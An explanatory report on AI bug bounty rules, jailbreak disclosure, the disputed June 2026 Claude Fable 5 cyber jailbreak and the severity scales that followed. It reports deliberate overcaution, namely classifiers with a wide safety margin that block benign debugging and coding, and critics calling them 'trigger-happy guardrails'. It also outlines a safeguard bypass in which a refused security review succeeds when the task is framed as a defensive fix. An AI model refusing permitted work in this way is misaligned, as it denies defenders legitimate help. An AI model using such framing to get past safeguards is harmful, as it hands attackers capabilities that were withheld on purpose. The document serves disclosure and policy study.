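If an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, OpenAI requires the behaviour to be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". OpenAI does not specify a number of attempts in its announcement, and that number greatly affects which attacks pass.

Suppose a researcher tries the invoice attack ten times and it works five times. The observed rate is 50%, but ten attempts are a small sample. One standard way to estimate the range of plausible true rates is the Wilson interval. If an attack succeeds in a share s of n attempts, the interval is

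(s + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) ± z / (1 + z²/n) × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With s = 0.5 and n = 10, this gives 0.50 ± 0.26, or roughly 24% to 76%. Fifty successes in 100 attempts narrow the range to between 40% and 60%.

The next table is based on the assumptions that an analyst accepts a report if at least half of the attempts succeed, that the attempts are independent, and that the attack has a fixed true success rate.

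| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 attempts | Chance of passing with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 30% | 15% | under 0.01% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | over 99.9% |

With ten attempts, an attack that works exactly 50% of the time meets the standard but fails the test 38% of the time, and one that works only 40% of the time passes nearly as often. A hundred attempts are enough to distinguish well between attacks that work 40% and 60% of the time, but an attack with a success rate close to 50% still passes or fails mostly by chance.

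Researchers can also repeat the test until they get a good result. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 15% chance of passing one batch of ten attempts, but about a 56% chance of passing at least one batch in five. A researcher who adjusted something between batches may submit only the best one without meaning to mislead. OpenAI's analysts would therefore do better to run a fixed number of fresh attempts themselves than to rely on the count in the report.

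### What the threshold does for triage

The rule lets analysts reject a report after far fewer attempts. If an attack works half the time, five attempts in a row will all fail only about 3% of the time, so an analyst who sees five failures can close the report with reasonable confidence. Without the rule, the analyst would need about 59 failures to rule out, with similar confidence, an attack that works 5% of the time. That many attempts would be a lot of work with agents, because each one can mean setting up a mailbox or a website and waiting for the agent to finish a task.

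Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes the problem that such a threshold solves. When staff could not reproduce a report, even with a clear video of the attack, they could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the behaviour occurred about once in a hundred attempts. Over the first year Google received more than 140 reports about generative AI. About one in six led a product team to make a change, a share similar to that in Google's other programmes. Most of the analysts' work went into reports that led to no change.

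### What the threshold misses

The number of people an attack harms depends on how many it reaches as well as how often it works. An attack that works 5% of the time, sent by mass email to 1,000 people, will harm about 50. One that works half the time but needs a prior relationship with the victim might reach ten people and harm five, yet only this second attack meets OpenAI's standard. Success rate would be more useful as a factor, alongside reach, in setting severity or the size of the reward than as a condition of acceptance.

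The measured rate also depends on the test. A researcher's test account may hold three emails, while a real employee's mailbox holds thousands, most of them unrelated to the attack. The agent might follow the planted text more often in one than in the other.

Under this rule, a researcher who finds an attack that works 5% of the time has to refine it until it works 50% of the time. That gives OpenAI better evidence, but it also means the researcher has built a more dangerous attack than the one they found. The researcher may instead publish or abandon the weaker version without reporting it.

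OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and OpenAI can take discrete steps to fix them. A rare but serious leak might qualify, particularly if the fix is as simple as blocking one type of link, but the researcher would have to do the work before finding out whether it did.

### Jailbreaks and the biological campaigns

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme. Its examples are mild, such as a model using rude language or giving information that anyone can find with a search engine. It runs private campaigns for certain severe harms, and researchers must apply to join them.

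OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions about biological and chemical safety that the model was supposed to refuse. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten, each in a new conversation and without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. Applications were open for three weeks.

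This test measures breadth, in line with the definition of a universal jailbreak, and is harder to pass than the 50% rule. A prompt that worked on each question half the time, independently, would succeed on all ten in only about one of every 1,000 attempts. Retrying improves a participant's odds, but a prompt that passes easily must be both broad and reliable.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the latest of these campaigns into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI now accepts applications continuously, and the programme will cover its newest models, starting with GPT-5.6. Participants must still sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

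### Should programmes exclude jailbreaks?

In its anniversary post, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the session of the person who uses them, which makes the harm hard to assess. Duplicates are hard to identify, which matters because Google rewards the first person to report a flaw. And any model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, so removing them all may be infeasible.

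The first reason is strong for an offensive joke but weak for instructions on making a weapon, because the weapon's victims may never have used the product. The third reason would also apply to prompt injection, yet Google pays for injections that harm a user. Prompt injection differs in that engineers can restrict the hijacked assistant's permissions. Duplicate reports are mainly an obstacle to paying for jailbreaks. A company could accept reports without offering rewards, or pay for a method once and credit later reporters.

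When Google launched its AI programme, Kotsovinos and Flynn also gave a practical reason for wanting people to report unsafe content through the feedback buttons inside each product. The buttons record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and plan long-term training across the whole model. This is a good reason to collect these details automatically with every report.

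Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found them unsuitable for reporting serious jailbreaks. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it as unsafe or as a harmful action, but Google doesn't acknowledge the report or offer a way to track it. On a separate form for legal complaints, users explain why the content is unlawful in their country, and Google warns that submitting the form does not guarantee any action. Neither tool lets the researcher describe the method, which matters more than any one bad answer when the jailbreak is universal.

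They also dispute that every repair takes long-term work, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Such defences would not remove the need for retraining, but they weaken the case for putting an urgent report in a queue designed for gradual improvement.

Some other companies give researchers almost no way to report model issues. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes these issues from its bounty and gives an email address for them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper had no way to learn whether anyone had read the email, though one unanswered email doesn't show that the company ignored the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to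 such silence, because a company that records a danger creates evidence that victims could later use against it. They cite legal scholars who raised this concern in 2024, but have no direct evidence that it explains any particular unanswered report.

### Non-disclosure agreements

Google sums up its disclosure policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". To qualify for a reward, researchers must give Google time to fix a flaw, but it does not try to control what they disclose later. It doesn't pay for jailbreaks, though. OpenAI pays for biological jailbreaks, but its NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

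Some secrecy is clearly justified, because anyone who copied a working jailbreak for biological weapons could use it until the developer blocked it, and perhaps on other companies' models after that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object that the agreements have no end date and cover far more than the dangerous details. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness, so an agreement meant to contain the jailbreak could leave other products exposed to it.

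Researchers who refuse to sign an NDA have few safe alternatives, and many publish on social media instead. After OpenAI announced an earlier biological bounty, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News complained that participants would be silenced and would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One wrote that the topic interested them but that an NDA was a lot to ask. Such comments can't show how many capable people stay away, since those who sign have promised to keep quiet.

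Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower NDAs. A researcher would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but could describe the work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period ends. The researcher could also notify governments and other affected developers. They want developers to publish their grading criteria, let an independent expert hear appeals, and accept reports all year across many kinds of harm. They also propose a central clearinghouse, so that the companies would not do the grading. OpenAI's July change meets their demand for year-round access in biology but keeps the NDA. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks requires no NDA but pays nothing.

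The UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute support programmes of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in September 2025 they compared the new bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic to vulnerability disclosure for ordinary software, and thought the bounties could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, examines how far cyber security methods carry over to AI safeguards. The two bodies distinguish bounty programmes, which pay for ways around a safeguard, from disclosure programmes, which accept them without necessarily paying. Google could take a middle course by accepting jailbreak methods through a disclosure programme, without first deciding how much to pay for duplicates.

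According to Professional Security, the advice draws partly on the institute's work with the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, where it helped judge attacks on AI agents. The two bodies also warn that a company that hasn't prepared properly may mishandle the reports it receives. A public form is therefore of little use until the company has people who can reproduce a jailbreak and a team that can act on it.

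### How typical these rules are

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods examined 264 companies from nine lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the standard file where websites publish security contacts, and collected 168 policies. They then closely studied the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages, with strong agreement, before one of them coded the rest.

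Of the 264 companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind, 40% ran bounties, and 16% accepted reports without paying. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that make models did best, as only 8% had no channel and about half mentioned AI. Among providers of data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel, although many of their products are harder for an outsider to reach than a public chatbot.

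The policies that mention AI accept and exclude much the same types of flaw as Google and OpenAI do. The researchers counted how often these policies explicitly accepted or excluded each type.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
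| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small, and the 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks is based on only 11 mentions. Even so, companies clearly accept flaws readily when they resemble a conventional breach, and disagree with each other about flaws that only produce bad text. Policies most often excluded flaws because they had no demonstrable impact (eight cases) or were expected behaviour for a model (seven). Five policies cited poor reproducibility, so OpenAI is not alone in its concern about unreliable attacks, though it is unusual in publishing a percentage.

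Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups. They call 46 "proactive" because these say how they handle AI flaws, and 115 "silent" because these have a reporting channel but do not mention AI. They call the remaining 103 "restrictive", which suggests more hostility than the data show, since 96 companies in the sample had no reporting channel. The silent group may be the most frustrating for a researcher with a prompt injection to report, who can learn whether the report is in scope only by sending it.

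Money does not seem to be the main obstacle once a company accepts AI reports. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised some protection from legal action for good-faith research, compared with 18% of the others. This may not help jailbreakers, because a promise that covers only in-scope research can exclude them.

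The study covers policies up to August 2025, before Google's AI programme and OpenAI's safety bounty. It examines companies' stated policies, which may differ from how their analysts treat a report. Its comparison with real incidents is most relevant to the dispute over jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues took 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and linked 320 to companies in their sample. Most incidents involved unsafe content, while company policies and academic research concentrated on technical attacks. Incident reports are a skewed sample, because journalists are much more likely to see a dangerous answer than a stolen email. But they do show that the content problems companies most often exclude from their bounties also occur outside researchers' tests.

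## The disputed Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

Google excludes jailbreaks from its rewards partly because their harm is hard to assess. In June 2026, a disagreement about the harm of one jailbreak led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its newest models worldwide for almost three weeks.

### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme, while Fable 5 was available to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable passes certain risky requests, including some about cybersecurity and biology, to a weaker model, Claude Opus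 4.8. Anyone who got around these safeguards might therefore gain access to abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of other companies' models were also a concern. Anthropic and the government now both had the report, but they had no shared scale for rating it.

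On June 12 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. These required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m.

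### What evidence was public

Almost all the public evidence on the first evening came from Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic added that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

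David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, gave the administration's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote in a post that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. He did not publish the partner's report.

Katie Moussouris gave the first technical description from outside the two sides on June 15, after reading the report at Anthropic's request. She founded the security firm Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request for a security review but complied when the researchers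 presented the work as defensive. Turning its answers into working test scripts then took several manual steps.

Lutnick's letter became public on June 16. As of June 26, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the severity as contested. Anthropic published the results of its comparison with other models on June 30, the day the government lifted the controls. The public therefore had little to judge the suspension by until it was nearly over.

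### Anthropic's case that the bypass was minor

A vendor can rate a jailbreak by what the model did or by what the attacker gained. Anthropic used the second approach, giving weaker models the same tasks to see whether they could match Fable's output in Amazon's report.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight models that Anthropic names for this part of the test could do the same, including the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that the report involved only routine defensive work that Fable's safeguards blocked out of caution.

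This test is good evidence about the outputs in the report. If an attacker can get the same result from Haiku, getting it from Fable adds little danger. But the test is weaker evidence of what else the technique could do. Known and planted flaws may be easy for many models to find, and a model that finds easy flaws when its safeguards fail might also find hard ones.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed an experiment to settle whether the reported bypass was serious. It would use valuable, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos had found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Testers who did not know where the flaw was would attack the code using Fable and the reported technique, while others used the two weaker models. If only the Fable group succeeded, the bypass would be serious. Anthropic's post does not describe such a test.

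Anthropic's two accounts also differ. The first, on June 12, mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities, not the exploit code. The comparison with other models suggests the code was not dangerous, but leaving it out made the statement a weaker basis for judging severity. Anthropic also had a large commercial interest in how severe the problem was judged to be, because it had filed to go public and its newest product was offline.

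Many security professionals agreed with the company. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 signed an open letter asking for an end to the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely so, at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signers use such models for their work, which gives weight to their view of what the models can do. However, Moussouris notes that the other signers had not read this particular report, so their view of it carries less weight.

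### The government's case

The government's main argument was about the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic had held Mythos back because of its hacking abilities, and the public version ran on the same model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Jeremy Kahn (2026) of *Fortune* points out that the defensive framing does not make the output safe, because a model must find a vulnerability before it can fix it, and an attacker could use the same process to look for targets.

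The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes this argument conditionally, saying that if people can easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the risks could be large enough that a government would intervene if they came from another technology. The condition matters because Anthropic maintained that this jailbreak did not give access to the model's dangerous capabilities.

Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. It did not explain which military uses the models made possible, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The essay also finds the legal basis uncertain, since someone who sends prompts to a model never receives the model itself. A source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials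 also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If this suspicion helped motivate the controls, they were partly a response to a problem that fixing Fable's safeguards could not solve.

Officials also distrusted Anthropic's response. Sacks wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A senior official called the company reckless in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the company never refused a fix, and that the first call included no technical details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Without a record of the calls, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. If the source's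 account is correct, Anthropic's engineers had too little information to reproduce the problem, let alone fix it.

The most serious claim in the Fox Business article is that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That would directly contradict Anthropic's rating. But the article does not name the other five companies or describe what they found, and Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

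US officials said the government did not rely on Amazon's word alone. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this kind of assessment. A US official also told Axios that the government had run its own tests. Neither official gave results, so their accounts don't help outsiders judge how severe the bypass was.

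There is a reasonable argument for acting before the evidence is complete. On June 12 nobody outside a few companies and agencies knew how far the technique could go, and a government can reverse a suspension but not a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. However, a suspension takes the model away from defenders. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. This means the government had technical contacts at Anthropic and could have compared findings with them first, although the approval doesn't show that a flaw discovered afterwards was harmless.

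The published evidence better supports Anthropic's rating for the outputs in Amazon's report. It is less certain how dangerous the technique could have been on harder targets.

### How Anthropic fixed it

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had arrived in Washington by June 14. They worked through the report with the government and Amazon, and Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour the report described. When this classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 handles it instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice.

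According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first changes not good enough, and that Anthropic made further fixes before the various agency heads approved. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

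Anthropic reports that its safeguards now block the specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, Fable may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and it includes no measurements. It also seems to conflict with the official's account of the first round of changes, although CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong in general while still wanting this gap closed.

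The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can weigh the extra false positives against the attacks prevented. Moussouris had predicted the problem in June, arguing that any attempt to block the behaviour would only make the model worse for defence. She later complained in a post of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while the bugs they are looking for remain.

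### The safety margin

Even before the change, Fable's classifiers blocked many harmless requests by design. If a classifier blocked only requests past the exact point where harm begins, small mistakes could let harmful requests through. Anthropic therefore has Fable also refuse requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable than for earlier models.

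In July Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
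| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, installing patches | Allow, though the margin catches some by mistake |

The margin explains how Anthropic could agree that someone had bypassed its safeguards and still call the result minor. A jailbreak that gets Fable to do something in the low-risk row bypasses the classifier without producing the behaviour the classifier exists to prevent. Most of Amazon's findings belong in that row, because other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The exploit code is harder to call minor, since writing exploits is in the high-risk row. Anthropic can reply that every model it tested wrote the same code, but a government analyst who saw Fable produce a blocked type of output had some reason to rate the jailbreak as more serious.

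### One technique and a whole class

The figure of over 99% applies to the technique in Amazon's report. To close the whole class, Anthropic would have to stop every method of getting the same kind of help from Fable, including methods nobody has tried yet. A team can measure how well the fix works against the reported technique by repeating the attack with variations. Testing whether the whole class is closed requires skilled people who know about the new classifier and are trying to beat it, and even if they failed for a long time, that would not prove that no method exists.

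Even at the first figure, an attacker who keeps retrying may get something through, although Anthropic says that what gets through is of little use. Its monitoring staff can also notice a pattern of repeated blocked requests, and the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose.

CNAS says new methods keep appearing because a classifier learns the line between harmful and harmless requests from examples. No set of examples fixes that line perfectly, so some harmful requests will always fall on the wrong side. Attackers have also become better at finding these requests. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute developed an automated method that improves an attack using only the model's visible responses. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. According to CNAS's account of Anthropic's documentation, the institute also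 took hours to develop a jailbreak for Fable that worked in single exchanges, and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

Anthropic says that no one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable by June 30, but that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible. It aims instead to ensure that jailbreaks are narrow or take a lot of resources to develop, and to find the serious ones before attackers do. Handling future reports well is therefore as important as fixing the problem in this one.

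### What changed in the handling of reports

Anthropic announced a team to monitor its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock. About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the suspension, so a company that leaves a report unread over a weekend could now have its product suspended. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against banks or power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

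Anthropic also opened a public programme on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable. The programme requires no non-disclosure agreement and pays no rewards. Anthropic's older jailbreak bounty selects participants by application and pays them on a sliding scale set by an internal rubric. Researchers who would refuse to sign an agreement can join the new programme, but without a reward they have less reason to spend weeks on a difficult attack.

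The government now has a formal role in the process. Anthropic has committed to investigate and triage significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate officials, and share its new safeguards so the government can test them independently. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Anthropic therefore has a strong incentive to report early, and perhaps to block more harmless requests than it otherwise would.

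These are commitments by one company. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process to receive jailbreak reports, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate the risk before officials choose a response. In June, Anthropic supplied the comparison across models, and the public saw it only after the government had decided. Anthropic has also begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that a developer and a government can at least rate the next report by the same criteria.

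## Scales for rating jailbreaks: Anthropic's draft and the Frontier Model Forum's version

In early July 2026, days after the US government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released its own scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. Like CVSS, both scales combine several judgements into one severity rating, but they start from how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

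### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to find its level.

| Axis | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: nothing beyond the tools attackers already have | 4: expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
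| Breadth | 0: works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with a single prompt, or on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | 0: takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The rater starts with capability gain, comparing the jailbroken model with vulnerability scanners, public attack tools and other available models. If the jailbreak adds nothing to these, the rater stops and records CJS-0, however many people know the technique. Output quality also counts. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, an attacker who needs an expert to pick out those three has gained less than one who receives only the three.

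Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker has to know about handling language models. The rater scores ease of weaponization as if the attacker already had the technique, so the difficulty of finding it counts only under discoverability.

The sum gives a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but never lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need its own response, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. Reviewers may also raise it if there is no quick fix, or if the jailbreak could become much worse in combination with another open finding. The ban on lowering the level stops a company from arguing down a high result, but the company can still choose low scores on the axes.

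Anthropic also published worked examples, which Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### The Forum's version

The Forum uses four similar ratings, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes what 0 and 3 mean for each rating.

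| Rating | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | The jailbroken model attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target, and attackers can't adapt it | Works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work |
| Ease of deployment | Highly skilled people must steer the model throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
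| Ease of discovery | Takes a very large computing budget, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

The first two ratings make up the jailbreak's severity score, and the other two make up its likelihood score. The rater adds these scores to get a final rating between low and critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Because of the ceiling, a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a serious rating by being popular or easy to use. The floor presumably keeps the rating high for a jailbreak with a very large gain, even if few people could find it.

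The Forum wants companies to still handle reports that score zero for capability gain, using their usual policies and ordinary cybersecurity ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbroken model that floods a website with traffic until the site fails. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak scores zero unless it produces a better attack than the ones for sale.

The Forum is accepting comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the scale in the meantime. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum also plans to test version 1.0 against different jailbreaks.

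### What the Forum changed

Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's. Some changes only rename terms ("breadth" became "scope" and "weaponization" became "deployment"), but others could change a rating.

The largest difference is at the top of the capability gain scale. Anthropic compares the output with the work of human experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that recovers half of a very strong model's hacking ability could therefore get the top score from Anthropic but not from the Forum, if that half is still expert-level. A jailbreak of a weak model can fit two of the Forum's scores. If the safeguards fail completely, the model performs as well as it would without them, which fits the description of 3. If free tools perform just as well, the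 jailbreak also fits the description of 0. The ceiling implies that the score should be 0, but the Forum could usefully make this explicit in the next version.

Anthropic gives a technique a discoverability score of zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, even if someone else could easily find it. The Forum bases its zero on the money, access and equipment needed to find the technique. The Forum's approach is safer, because another researcher or a criminal can find a simple technique while the first reporter stays silent. Anthropic's reviewers may raise a level but not lower it, and Tom's Hardware describes no such rule in the Forum's version.

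### Log4Shell

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging component that many Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines one jailbroken model that finds it that month, when no other tool can, and another that finds it today. Both models produce the same output, but the first jailbreak is serious and the second is rated CJS-0 because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

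The Forum's scale gives the same result for today's model, with a capability gain of zero. For December 2021, the gain would be above zero, but the rater would need to know what else the model could do without its safeguards to decide whether it reached 3. If the technique could find only this one flaw, its scope would be 0, which might lower the final rating. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the level for a single output of this importance.

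Log4Shell remained dangerous after it became public, because many systems still lacked the patch and anyone could scan for them. The jailbreak's score drops because the jailbreak no longer contributes to that danger. A company deciding how urgently to patch its own software should therefore look at the software flaw's rating, and use the jailbreak rating only to decide how urgently the model needs repair.

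### The Fable 5 report on both scales

On the facts Anthropic has stated, the report that led to Fable's suspension clearly rates CJS-0 and the lowest rating on the Forum's scale, because it showed no capability gain. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique, so even an informational finding can lead to a fix.

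Officials described a much more serious bypass that gave people the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If they were right, the scores would be roughly as follows.

| Axis | What people reported | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Access to the model's full cyber abilities | The top score on both scales |
| Breadth or scope | Several known and planted flaws, and exploit code for one | Above 0 on both scales |
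| Ease of weaponization or deployment | A simple request, then several manual steps | Near the middle on both scales |
| Discoverability or ease of discovery | An everyday coding request, first reported in confidence | Disputable on Anthropic's scale, high on the Forum's |

These scores would put the bypass in the upper part of either scale. Discoverability is disputable because the technique fits both of Anthropic's descriptions. Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris's account, in which Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. Developers routinely ask for fixes, so the technique was easy enough to count as public. But Amazon had reported it in confidence, which would score a zero. Once Moussouris described it openly on June 15, that reason for a zero no longer applied.

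Moussouris argues that a model helping defenders fix and test code has not escaped a guardrail. On that view, the researchers got the model to do a job it should do, so there is no jailbreak to rate.

Both sides could therefore have used either scale correctly and reached opposite results. Nearly all of the difference comes from capability gain, so with a shared scale they would at least have known what to test. Zvi Mowshowitz's proposed experiment on harder targets would have provided the missing score.

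### The axes proposed by CNAS

Before either scale appeared, CNAS proposed that the US government judge jailbreaks on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is close to Anthropic's breadth but extends beyond cybersecurity. It ranges from a technique that works for one prompt, to one that works across a domain, to one that works in several domains. Unlocks means how dangerous the released content is, and CNAS puts already available capabilities at the low end. Diffusion is the number of people who can obtain or reproduce the technique, from a single sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

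Depth has no direct equivalent in the other two scales. A jailbreak may work for a single question, for a longer conversation, or for an agent carrying out a long task. The UK's AI Security Institute took much longer to make its Fable jailbreak work on agent tasks than in single exchanges. A jailbreak that works on agent tasks can get the model to do much of the attacker's work instead of only answering questions. The Forum's ease of deployment criterion covers part of depth, because its top score requires an automated attack, but it combines automation with how little skill the user needs.

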